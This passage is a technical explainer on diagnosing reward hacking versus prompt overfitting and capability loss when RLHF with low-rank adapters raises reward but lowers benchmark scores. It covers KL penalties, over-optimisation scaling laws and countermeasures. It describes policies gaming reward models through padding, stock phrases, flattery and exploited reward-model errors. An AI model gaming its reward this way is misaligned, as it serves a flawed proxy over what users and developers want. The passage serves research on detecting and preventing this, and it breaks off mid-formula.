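# Telling reward hacking from adapter overfitting when RLHF reward rises and general capability falls

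## RLHF with a low-rank adapter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which responses are better. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Retraining every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many developers instead train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of new weights added to a network whose original weights stay fixed.

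In some of these runs, the average reward climbs steadily while the model's scores fall on tests of arithmetic, coding or general knowledge that were not used in training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar pattern as recurring and illustrates it with a sketch, not plotted from data, in which the reward keeps rising while downstream evaluations peak and then decline. Lambert attributes the misleading gains in reward to regions of the reward model that do not correspond to real use, which is one possible explanation among several. The two curves alone don't show how much of the extra reward reflects real improvement or why the other scores fell.

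### The three stages and a single update

According to Lambert, the canonical RLHF recipe comes from OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model and has three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate roughly 10,000 examples of good answers, so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text. The second stage trains a reward model. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a copy of the fine-tuned model, altered to output a single number, learns to score the response they chose above the one they rejected. Its training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ is the logistic function, so the loss shrinks as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. The third stage is reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model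 to increase its scores. InstructGPT's developers used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning terms, the language model being trained is the policy, a distribution over possible responses to a prompt. The reward model's score is the proxy reward, because it stands in for the quality people actually want, which is the gold reward. Researchers cannot compute the gold reward directly, so they estimate it with human judges or a stronger reward model kept out of training. A newer method related to RLHF, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, as in mathematics. Results from that setting apply only partly to RLHF, because a checking program and a learned model of human preferences fail in different ways.

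In each update, the policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model gives each complete response one score. The training program converts each score into an advantage, which is how far the score is above or below what was expected for that prompt. It then adjusts the weights to make the tokens (word pieces) of better-than-expected responses more probable and those of worse ones less probable.

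The two most discussed algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), differ mainly in how they compute the advantage. PPO trains an additional network, the value function, to predict the reward, and measures each response against that prediction. GRPO works without a value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

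Suppose four responses to one prompt score 1, 2, 2 and 3. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so GRPO assigns advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 11, 12, 12 and 13 would produce the same update, because only the scores relative to the rest of the group matter. If the highest-scoring response differs from the others only in being longer, the update makes long responses more likely.

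### The objective and its penalty

Left to itself, this process would pursue the reward model's score wherever it led. The usual objective therefore subtracts a charge for moving away from the starting point:

maximise over π:  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response that the policy π generates to it, and r(x, y) is the proxy reward. E is the average over prompts and responses, and the KL term is also averaged over the training prompts. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the policy from the start of reinforcement learning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference model, and β, the KL coefficient, is the penalty per unit of divergence. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. β is chosen before the run, so its value does not measure how far the policy has moved.

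The penalty may be missing. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, GRPO runs in this widely used open-source training library use β = 0 by default. A user who doesn't change this setting maximises only the first term.

KL divergence has a short definition. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) · log( P(i) / Q(i) ).

Take a prompt with only two possible responses, "Yes" and "No". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training, the policy gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.1. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the policy from the reference is

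0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

Identical distributions have a KL divergence of zero. Swapping P and Q in the example changes the divergence to 0.511, so KL is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it one.

If the reward model scores "Yes" at 1 and "No" at 0, the shift raises the expected proxy reward from 0.5 to 0.9. At β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.037, and the objective rises from 0.5 to 0.863. At β = 1 the penalty is 0.368, and the objective rises only to 0.532, so the policy gains almost nothing from the shift. The best policy at β = 1 would put just 0.73 on "Yes". The calculation is the same whether or not "Yes" is the right answer. The penalty limits good and bad changes alike, and for a given penalty the policy will make the changes that most increase the reward model's score.

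The order of the two distributions also matters in practice. Lambert notes that when the policy comes first, the penalty is large if the policy puts substantial probability on text to which the reference model assigns very low probability. There are far too many possible responses to sum over, so training programs estimate the divergence from responses the policy has just generated, by comparing the log-probabilities that the two models assign to them.

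### What the adapter changes

Let W be one of the network's weight matrices, with m rows and n columns. Ordinary fine-tuning may alter every entry. LoRA freezes W and computes with

W + (α/r) · B · A

where B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. Only A and B train. The number r is the rank, typically something like 16, and it caps the rank of the weight change: however long the run lasts, the adapter can alter that layer's output along at most r independent directions.

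*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026), a survey of the technique, shows that an adapter of rank r for an m × n matrix trains (m + n)r numbers instead of mn. For a square matrix of side 4,096 and a rank of 16, that is 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%. The survey also cites a LoRA run on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that trained 37.7 million parameters and cut the memory requirement from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The developer also chooses which matrices receive an adapter. The original LoRA adapted only two of the matrices in each attention block, and later variants leave the choice open.

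The factor α/r scales the adapter's change to the weights. Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration*, a guide to training with adapters, describes an α of twice the rank as typical, which gives a scale of 2. Its quick-start command uses a rank of 32 and an α of 16, which gives a scale of 0.5. The same product BA would therefore change the weights four times as much under the first setting as under the second. The guide also recommends a learning rate about ten times higher for adapters than for full fine-tuning (0.00001 against 0.000001 for GRPO). Rank limits the directions in which a layer's weights can move, but how far they move depends much more on the scale, the learning rate and the number of steps. Even a tiny adapter can therefore change the model's behaviour considerably.

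An adapter also lets one network serve as both the policy and the reference for the KL penalty, so the developer does not need to hold a second copy in memory. Training normally starts with B at zero, so the policy and the frozen network are the same model at the first step. Later, switching the adapter off removes the term (α/r)BA and leaves W exactly as it was. PyTorch's *disable_adapter* function does this temporarily. Hugging Face offers a PPO workflow that saves more memory by giving a single base model one adapter for the reward model and another for the policy. The base model also supplies the reference probabilities. Hugging Face labels the feature experimental and warns that nobody has tested its convergence extensively.

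All of this assumes that reinforcement learning started from the frozen weights, and often it did not. Suppose the developer also ran supervised fine-tuning through an adapter and never merged it, that is, never permanently added its contribution to W. Reinforcement learning then starts from W plus the supervised adapter. If training continues on that same adapter, or if the program disables every adapter at once, switching off gives the model from before supervised fine-tuning, which is the wrong reference. The penalty then pulls the policy towards a model without the supervised training, and the measured KL includes drift that reinforcement learning did not cause. Comparing benchmark scores against the bare network has the same problem, because it counts any loss from the supervised stage as an effect of reinforcement learning.

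The mistake is easy to catch, because the measured KL should be zero, up to rounding, before the first update. It is also easy to avoid. An early version (0.7.10) of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* gives three ways to do so in direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model but still needs a reference model. The developer can keep two full copies of the model, merge the supervised adapter and train a new one on top, or load the supervised adapter twice under different names and train only one of the two. If the base model is stored at reduced precision, a standard merge lowers performance by 1–2%, according to the guide. In the 2026 edition, *DPO Trainer* uses the model's state before training as the reference if the user supplies none. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and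 colleagues (2026) ran all three stages of RLHF through adapters of rank 256 with α at 512, and correctly measured KL from the supervised model rather than the one they had started with.

### Three faults that share a pair of curves

Consider a company that trains a model on a few thousand customer-support questions. The reward goes up. Several quite different things may have happened.

The model may have learned that long, confident replies score well whether or not they solve the customer's problem. This would be reward hacking, which means earning proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the intended goal. The run enters reward over-optimisation when further gains in proxy reward reduce gold reward. Scores would rise on new support questions as well as the training ones, because the reward model overrates such replies on any question.

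The model may instead have learned the particular products and complaints in its training questions, and score no better than before on next month's questions. This is prompt overfitting, a gain in proxy reward on the training prompts that does not carry over to new prompts of the same kind.

Alternatively, the support replies may really have improved, according to human judges and on both old and new questions, while the model got worse at algebra. This is capability loss, a fall in performance on tasks unrelated to the training prompts. Researchers also call it forgetting or the alignment tax.

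Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. In overfitting, accuracy improves on the training data but degrades on held-out data for the same task. In over-optimisation, the model does get better at the proxy objective, but "the metric itself was never quite right." He gives two examples, neither of which memorising the training data would explain: verbose answers that help no more than short ones, and the repetition of rare tokens that raise the score through some accident of the reward model's training.

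Lambert's chapter on regularisation is less careful to separate capability loss from over-optimisation. It uses "over-optimization" for a model that learns too much from a given reward, so that performance outside the training distribution drops. But a policy can get worse at algebra while gold reward on support questions is still rising, and it can exploit its reward model without getting worse at algebra. When reward rises and benchmarks fall, the falling benchmarks, taken at face value, are capability loss. Neither the reward curve nor the benchmark curve can show whether the run also suffers from over-optimisation or prompt overfitting. One fault can also contribute to another, as when a policy that has learned to pad its replies runs out of space on a mathematics test.

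Reinforcement learning does not always reduce general capability. InstructGPT regressed on public language benchmarks, and Lambert describes how its developers mixed pretraining text into the objective to repair the regressions. He also points to Tülu 3, an open model that kept its abilities across a broad set of tasks after a reinforcement-learning stage that used only mathematics prompts. That stage used verifiable rewards, so it is weaker evidence about runs with a learned reward model.

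"Adapter overfitting" is a loose name for both prompt overfitting and capability loss. The name is loose because the original weights never change in a LoRA run, so every difference between policy and reference sits in the adapter, whatever caused it. Switching the adapter off restores the benchmark scores, but it would also restore them if the whole problem were reward hacking, so this test doesn't identify the cause. Only prompt overfitting is overfitting in Lambert's sense. If a model generalises perfectly to new support questions but can no longer do algebra, it has lost a skill that the training did nothing to protect, without overfitting the support questions.

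The reward model can also overfit. In workflows like the ones that Hugging Face and Hollinsworth and colleagues describe, the reward model is itself a LoRA adapter trained on a limited set of preference pairs. If it overfits those pairs, it may give high scores to a phrase that happened to be common among the preferred responses. The policy then learns to repeat the phrase on both training prompts and new ones, while human judges see no improvement or a decline. This looks like over-optimisation, but it is caused by the reward model's earlier overfitting to its preference data.

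Lambert lists this estimation error as one source of failure, along with the reward model's inability to fit human preferences at all and faults in the policy's optimisation. He calls it an open question which of them does the damage. He reports one suggestive experiment by Bai and colleagues in 2022, who split a preference dataset in half and trained a separate reward model on each part. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the reward model used for training stopped transferring to the other one. Since both halves came from the same dataset, accidents of the sample likely explain at least some of that gap. A developer who responds to such a gap by shrinking the policy's adapter is changing the wrong component, because the reward model will keep scoring the same phrase too highly until someone retrains it, probably on more preference data.

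## How reward over-optimisation arises

In the standard recipe, the reward model learns from human comparisons between pairs of responses written by the supervised model, so it is most accurate on that kind of text. Reinforcement learning then changes what the policy writes, while the reward model stays fixed. After enough updates, the reward model is scoring text unlike any that people compared.

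Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how much accuracy a reward model loses on responses unlike its training data. They collected responses that policies generated during RLHF and looked for tokens that would not occur at that point in the reward model's training data. They paired each response with one the starting model had generated for the same prompt, and checked whether the reward model and a larger gold model ranked the pair the same way. The two models agreed on 75.91% of pairs without such tokens, about the same as on ordinary test data, but on only 58.10% of pairs with them, where guessing would give 50%. The share of responses with such tokens also grew during training.

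More comparisons of the same kind would not fully solve the problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a developer with unlimited comparisons of the supervised model's responses. A reward model of finite size still can't reproduce human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for those responses. The best approximation for a later policy's responses is usually different. The two match only at the first update, after which the developer is using the wrong reward model.

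Errors on unfamiliar text would matter less if training did not select for them. But each update makes high-scoring responses more probable, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus an independent random error, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average, and the other point is luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors:

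expected gold gain = proxy gain · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error)).

Errors like these make the reward curve too optimistic, but they can't make gold reward fall, because if half of the proxy gain is real, gold reward still rises as the proxy gain grows. Gold reward can fall only if the errors have much heavier tails than a normal distribution or the relation between proxy and gold reward changes as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues think the changing relation is the main cause, and they illustrate it with length. If longer answers are always better among the responses that people compared, the reward model will learn to score longer answers higher everywhere. Longer answers do remain better until the policy writes answers longer than any in the data, and beyond some length the extra words no longer help.

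The same thing can happen in a single GRPO update. In the earlier example of four responses scoring 1, 2, 2 and 3, the update made the last response more probable because its advantage was positive. If that response was really the worst of the four, its advantage had the wrong sign, and the next batch will contain more responses like it. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) assume in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such flipped signs often cause reward hacking, and they base a countermeasure on this assumption.

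### The rise and fall of gold reward

Gao and colleagues wanted to track gold reward over many runs, but collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxy scores and recorded the gold scores. Because the gold model supplied the labels, its scores were correct by definition, and any growing gap between the two scores came from the proxy.

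They optimised with PPO and with best-of-n sampling. The PPO runs mostly used a policy of 1.2 billion parameters and no KL penalty. They describe ordinary PPO training and do not mention adapters. Best-of-n sampling involves no training. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and they keep the response that the proxy model scores highest. A larger n means more optimisation.

Gao and colleagues measured distance as d = √KL, where KL is the divergence of the optimised policy from the initial one. They found that two simple formulas fitted the gold reward, counted from zero at the start:

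best-of-n:  R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning:  R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here β, a constant fitted to the results, describes how quickly the gains erode. It is not the KL coefficient from the RLHF objective, which is also written β and was zero in most of these runs. Similarly, α is not the adapter's scaling factor, which uses the same symbol.

The formula for reinforcement learning gives the point at which more optimisation starts to do harm. Its slope is

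dR/dd = α − β log d − β,

which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at d* = exp(α/β − 1), and the gold reward there is βd*. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, values chosen only for illustration, d* = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5. Squaring gives a KL of about 20 nats, the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms. The gold reward at the peak is about 1.8.

The peak is broad. In this example, the gold reward is 1.71 at 10 nats and 1.66 at 40 nats, both within 8% of the maximum. Gao and colleagues observed that proxy reward eventually grows roughly in proportion to d, so it would about double between 10 and 40 nats. A developer watching the proxy reward would see large gains, and a small panel of human judges could easily miss that quality had stopped improving. The damage is obvious only later. The gold reward falls to 0.79 at 100 nats, and at about 148 nats the policy is no better than when it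 started.

The location of the peak also depends heavily on β. With α still at 1, the peak is at about 7 nats when β is 0.5 and about 106 nats when β is 0.3. In the experiments, larger proxy models had a smaller β and nearly the same α, so policies could move further before gold reward began to fall. A KL limit that worked with one reward model is therefore a poor guide to the limit for another. The formula is also only a fit to the data. Gao and colleagues point out that its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training.

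More preference data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxy models barely beat chance, whatever their size, which matters for small projects. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training for four passes over the same comparisons did not improve it. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one of 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

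One of their examples shows how odd the selected responses can be. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, the response that a small proxy model scored highest was "A sponge", at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. With 100 candidates, the top response was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. With 30,000, it was a pothole, which scored 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on the gold model. The gold model therefore rated the pothole above the sponge, the usual answer to the riddle. The gold model is a stand-in for people, and these experiments don't account for its own errors.

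### The KL penalty in these experiments

The KL penalty is the usual defence against over-optimisation, so Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with several KL coefficients. At any given KL distance from the initial policy, the runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy reward but no measurably higher gold reward. The distance predicted the gold reward, and adding the coefficient did not improve the prediction.

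The KL penalty made the runs settle at a smaller KL, but it did not improve the policy's responses at a given KL. Gao and colleagues compare this to early stopping, since a developer could have got the same gold reward by training without the penalty and ending the run sooner. The penalty is still useful for unattended runs, which may settle before their gold reward collapses if the penalty is suitable. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and it comes from one policy size and one reward-model size.

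KL was also a poor measure for comparing methods, because PPO used far more of it than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same optimisation. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL.

### How many comparisons a policy can exploit

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They find that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), so the smaller of log M and K limits the gain.

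They derive the rule in a simplified model. Every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. They prove that no policy can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Best-of-n sampling shows how K limits the reward a policy can reach. For large n, choosing the best of n responses moves the policy about log n − 1 nats from the reference. The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. Each additional nat therefore lets the policy choose from about 2.7 times as many candidates, but the best candidate's reward grows only with roughly the square root of the number of nats. Even with perfect knowledge of the gold reward, a policy that stays close to the reference can't concentrate on the very best responses.

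M limits the policy for a different reason, which is that M comparisons involve at most 2M distinct responses. In the simplified model, the labels give no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than choose the best compared response that suits the prompt. About 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt, and the best of these again lies about √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also show that a suitable set of comparisons comes within a constant factor of this limit.

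Returns on data diminish fast. If every response suited every prompt, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the ceiling by only about 40%. The rule also suggests letting K grow with log M, because a smaller budget leaves information in the comparisons unused and a larger one risks over-optimisation. It doesn't give a budget in nats for a PPO run, since p is unknown and PPO uses KL much less efficiently than the idealised policy.

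The theorem explains why gold reward stops rising, but not why it falls. The proof that the ceiling can be reached uses a proxy equal to the average gold reward given the data. Optimising this proxy harder may not raise expected gold reward, but it can't lower it, because the proxy's scores are always right on average. Gold reward falls only if the reward model systematically overrates the responses the policy moves towards, as Dai and colleagues measured.

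To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They optimised against each proxy by best-of-N sampling and by policy tilting, which gives high-scoring responses more weight without training a policy. They then recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy achieved on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. √log M accounted for 97–99% of the variance in this peak reward when the labels had no errors, and about 95–96% when noise changed about a third of them.

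The evidence for slow growth is good, since growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker, because each fit used only ten reward models and plain log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. The researchers increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so some of the benefit may have come from a greater variety of prompts. They did not run a matching test of K. They also trained no policy, so the study has no direct evidence about reinforcement learning through an adapter.

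### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO and similar methods over-optimise too, although they have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. In place of gold reward, they used each model's win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred its summaries to those in the dataset.

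As the permitted KL grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With a loose KL constraint, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then deteriorated, but the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the similarity between the curves is weak evidence of a common cause.

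Repeating the data can't have caused a decline this early, because the model had not yet trained on any pair twice. A run of less than one epoch therefore can't be assumed to be safe.

### What it looks like in the text

Length is the best-documented symptom. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments, optimised policies wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better. Rafailov and colleagues found that length alone predicted more of DPO's implicit reward (the log-ratio between the trained model's and the reference model's probabilities) in smaller models and in models held closer to the reference. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features. A low-rank adapter might have a similar effect, but they did not test one.

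Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to the training objective. This changed the relation between KL and win rate, but the models still over-optimised, perhaps even more. A developer therefore cannot conclude from stable reply length that the reward is sound.

Stock phrases, such as apologies or a closing offer of further help, can spread in the same way if they are common in the preferred responses. The policy can easily add them to any reply.

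Flattery is harder to detect because the human judgements may be at fault. If raters prefer responses that agree with them, a reward model that favours agreement has learned correctly from their labels, so comparing proxy reward with new ratings from the same people would show no gap. Gao and colleagues identify this mismatch between labels and actual intent as a further source of over-optimisation that their experiments do not capture. To detect it, a developer needs judges who can check whether an answer is right, or a different measure of success, such as whether the customer's problem was solved.

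### Countermeasures and their limits

Researchers have tried to make the reward harder to exploit, to refresh it during training, and to keep the policy where the reward is accurate. The main results below all use a gold reward model instead of people to judge outputs, which makes the results easy to compare but leaves out most of the inconsistency in human judgement.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They then optimised either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. In best-of-n sampling, neither method over-optimised, even when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Averaging the scores without the penalty failed with the flipped labels, because one model that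 badly overrates a response can still pull up the average.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The ensembles reduced it, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. This suggests that an ensemble lets the developer use a much weaker penalty, but can't replace the penalty altogether.

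An ensemble of reward models helps only where its members disagree. Five models trained on the same comparisons may all learn to favour long answers, and their agreement then looks like confidence. Ono and colleagues report that earlier researchers found policies exploiting this kind of shared error. Dai and colleagues, whose comparison included ensembles of four, found that most of the existing methods they tested still over-optimised.

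Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes addresses the cause more directly. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds in which the latest policy wrote new responses, the gold model compared them, and a retrained reward model guided another run of PPO. The models were small, with 410 million parameters in the policy and 70 million in most of the reward models. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once KL passed about 200 nats, but in later rounds it stayed positive at similar KL. Improvement slowed after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

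The starting point of each round also mattered, and restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous policy, a policy that had already over-optimised did not recover, even with a better reward model. Interpolating between old and new weights helped on average but did not fix the worst runs. A developer using an adapter can easily restart by discarding it and returning to the supervised model. Wolf and colleagues did not study adapters, but their results suggest restarting this way rather than trying to repair an over-optimised adapter with further training.

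Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model without collecting new labels, by giving more weight in the old comparisons to responses that the current policy is more likely to write. In their experiments on summarisation and chatbot tasks, this improved on standard PPO. But the method can only reweight existing comparisons, so it will work poorly once the policy writes responses that are rare in the data.

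Dai and colleagues propose behaviour-supported regularisation, which keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. They train the reward model both to score its training responses and to predict their next tokens. During PPO, any token ruled out by this prediction gets the lowest possible value, and the values of other tokens are unchanged. The policy therefore learns to avoid unfamiliar text without being penalised for every departure from the initial policy. With proxy reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, gold reward kept rising along with proxy reward. Runs with an ordinary KL penalty over-optimised at smaller distances from the initial policy.

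This method is only as reliable as the reward model is on familiar text. If reviewers consistently rewarded padding, padded replies are familiar, and the method does not correct their inflated scores. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a well-trained reward model, and that prompts unlike any in its training data may have no familiar response.

Ono and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and modify the policy update. For each response, they calculate the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would flip the sign of the advantage. They call this distance Δ and multiply the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is a threshold recalculated for every batch. If ε is 0.1, a response with a Δ of 0.5 keeps 80% of its influence, while one with a Δ of 0.125 keeps 20%. If Δ is smaller than ε, the factor is negative and the update reverses direction. For a given advantage,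 responses whose internal representation is farther from their group's average have a smaller Δ and lose more influence.

Ono and colleagues tested this on summarisation and instruction-following tasks against methods including ensembles and behaviour-supported regularisation, and report less reward hacking and the highest win rate in most settings. But the sign can be stable and still wrong: if the reward model strongly associates length with quality, a small change to its final layer will not reverse the sign for a long reply, and the policy will keep learning to write long replies.

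### Why falling benchmarks don't settle the question

Gao and colleagues scored responses to instructions like those used in training, and did not separately test arithmetic or general knowledge. Their curves show when a policy gets worse at what the gold model rewards, but its other abilities may decline at a different point.

Over-optimisation and a fall on unrelated benchmarks can therefore each occur without the other. If the customer-support run followed the illustrative curve with its peak at 20 nats, its algebra scores could already have fallen at 10 nats, while the replies were still improving. The scores could also be holding steady at 100 nats, when the replies had lost more than half of their peak improvement. To establish over-optimisation, the developer has to judge support replies from several points in the run and find that they got worse while the reward model's score went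 up.

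## How a low-rank adapter can overfit

A policy can also raise its proxy reward by learning things that hold only for its training prompts. Even a small adapter has enough parameters to do this. It often trains less than 1% of the network's weights, but in a large network that is still millions of parameters, far more than it takes to remember something useful about a few thousand prompts.

### How much an adapter can store

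A rank-8 adapter adds (4,096 + 4,096) × 8 = 65,536 trainable parameters for each 4,096 by 4,096 matrix it adapts. In a model with 32 layers and four such attention matrices per layer, adapting all 128 matrices takes about 8.4 million trainable parameters.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which neural networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, this adapter could hold nearly 17 million bits. Suppose a run uses 3,000 prompts, and to score well on each one the policy must store which of 16 kinds of reply the reward model scores highest. Choosing one of 16 takes 4 bits, so the whole list takes 12,000 bits, less than a thousandth of what the adapter could hold. The 2-bit figure comes from very long training on synthetic data, and a short RLHF run won't get near it, but the margin is so large that the exact figure hardly matters.

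Reinforcement learning also gives the adapter little to store. In supervised fine-tuning, each token of an example answer carries about 1 bit, so an answer of 500 tokens provides up to 500 bits. In RLHF, a whole response gets one score. In its basic form, the update multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability by the advantage. That gradient depends only on the policy and the response it wrote, so the update can carry information about the reward only through the advantage. This gives a limit for each response:

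information about the reward ≤ H(advantage) ≤ log₂ B,

where H is entropy and B is the number of distinguishable levels of advantage. If a program marks answers right or wrong, the limit is about 1 bit.

Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 responses to each, so by this estimate the run could absorb about 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter on all the model's weight matrices has 3 million parameters. A rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning on these problems and on easier school mathematics. In a larger experiment with Qwen3 8B, adapters of various ranks and full fine-tuning made almost identical progress and scored similarly on held-out competition problems. All these runs used verifiable rewards.

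A learned reward model gives finer scores, so its advantages can carry more information. With 256 distinguishable levels, each response can provide at most 8 bits. Ten passes over 3,000 prompts, with 8 responses per prompt in each pass, produce 240,000 responses and at most 1.9 million bits. That is still about a ninth of what the rank-8 adapter could hold.

A low rank does not prevent memorising. An adapter with enough capacity to learn everything in the rewards, which is useful to a developer who wants the policy to learn, also has enough to fit incidental details of particular prompts.

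The limit applies to what the policy can learn about the reward, not to how far its weights move. Each update changes many weights, and most of those changes depend on what the policy happened to write. Training can therefore change the model a great deal even if the policy learns very little about the reward.

### How prompt overfitting arises

Suppose a third of the company's training questions come from owners of one router with a firmware bug, and the reward model rightly gives higher scores to replies that suggest a firmware update. The policy could learn to recognise the symptoms of the bug, or it could learn to suggest a firmware update whenever a customer mentions a bad connection. Both habits raise the training reward, but only the first will help next month, when the questions are about other devices. With a larger and more varied set of prompts, the second habit would lower the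 reward more often. A small set doesn't always lead to overfitting, though. In some runs, training on a single mathematics problem has improved accuracy on many others.

Repeated passes over the same prompts make the problem worse. The policy writes new responses on each pass, whereas supervised fine-tuning would repeat the same text, but the reward model doesn't change, so its errors on those prompts persist. If it overrates any mention of a refund in reply to one particular question, ten passes with 8 responses each give the policy 80 chances to mention a refund and have that behavior reinforced.

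GRPO's standard normalisation adds to the effect. After several passes, four replies to a familiar question might score 2.00, 2.01, 2.01 and 2.02. Normalising them gives the same advantages as the earlier scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3, so the run keeps making full-sized updates on differences that are too small to mean anything. With a right-or-wrong reward, by contrast, a prompt that the policy always answers correctly gives advantages of zero and stops affecting the weights.

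PPO and GRPO can also take several gradient steps on one batch of responses before the policy generates new ones. The later steps train the updated policy on old responses, so the run starts to resemble supervised fine-tuning on the replies that scored well. Both algorithms usually stop changing a token's probability once it has moved too far, which limits the effect but doesn't remove it.

A high learning rate or adapter scale makes each step larger, so a few prompts can change the policy a lot before others correct it. The size of the steps is hard to judge from the settings. Thinking Machines Lab shows that with Adam, the usual optimiser, the size of the first updates depends on the product of α, the initial scale of A and the learning rate of B. Doubling α and halving B's learning rate gives the same run, apart from the effect of a small constant in Adam.

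Changing the rank can also change the size of the steps. The product BA is a sum of r pieces, each with the same expected change at the first step, and dividing by r turns the sum into an average. With α fixed at 32, the expected first change is therefore the same at every rank. Early learning curves at different ranks were so similar that the researchers worried a bug had made the program ignore the rank. But if α is set to twice the rank, going from rank 16 to rank 256 makes the expected first change 16 times as large. If benchmark scores then fall, the developer can't tell whether the higher rank or the larger steps caused the drop.

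Updates also change the model more as training goes on, even if the learning rate is constant. B starts at zero, so at first changes to A have almost no effect on the model. As B grows, the same change to A has a larger effect, so a learning rate that looks safe for the first hundred steps may be too high later.

The sign of prompt overfitting is a gap in the same proxy reward between training prompts and new ones. The developer sets aside some prompts before the run, samples responses to both sets in the same way, and scores them with the reward model used in training. The gap is

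[R_train(policy) − R_train(reference)] − [R_new(policy) − R_new(reference)],

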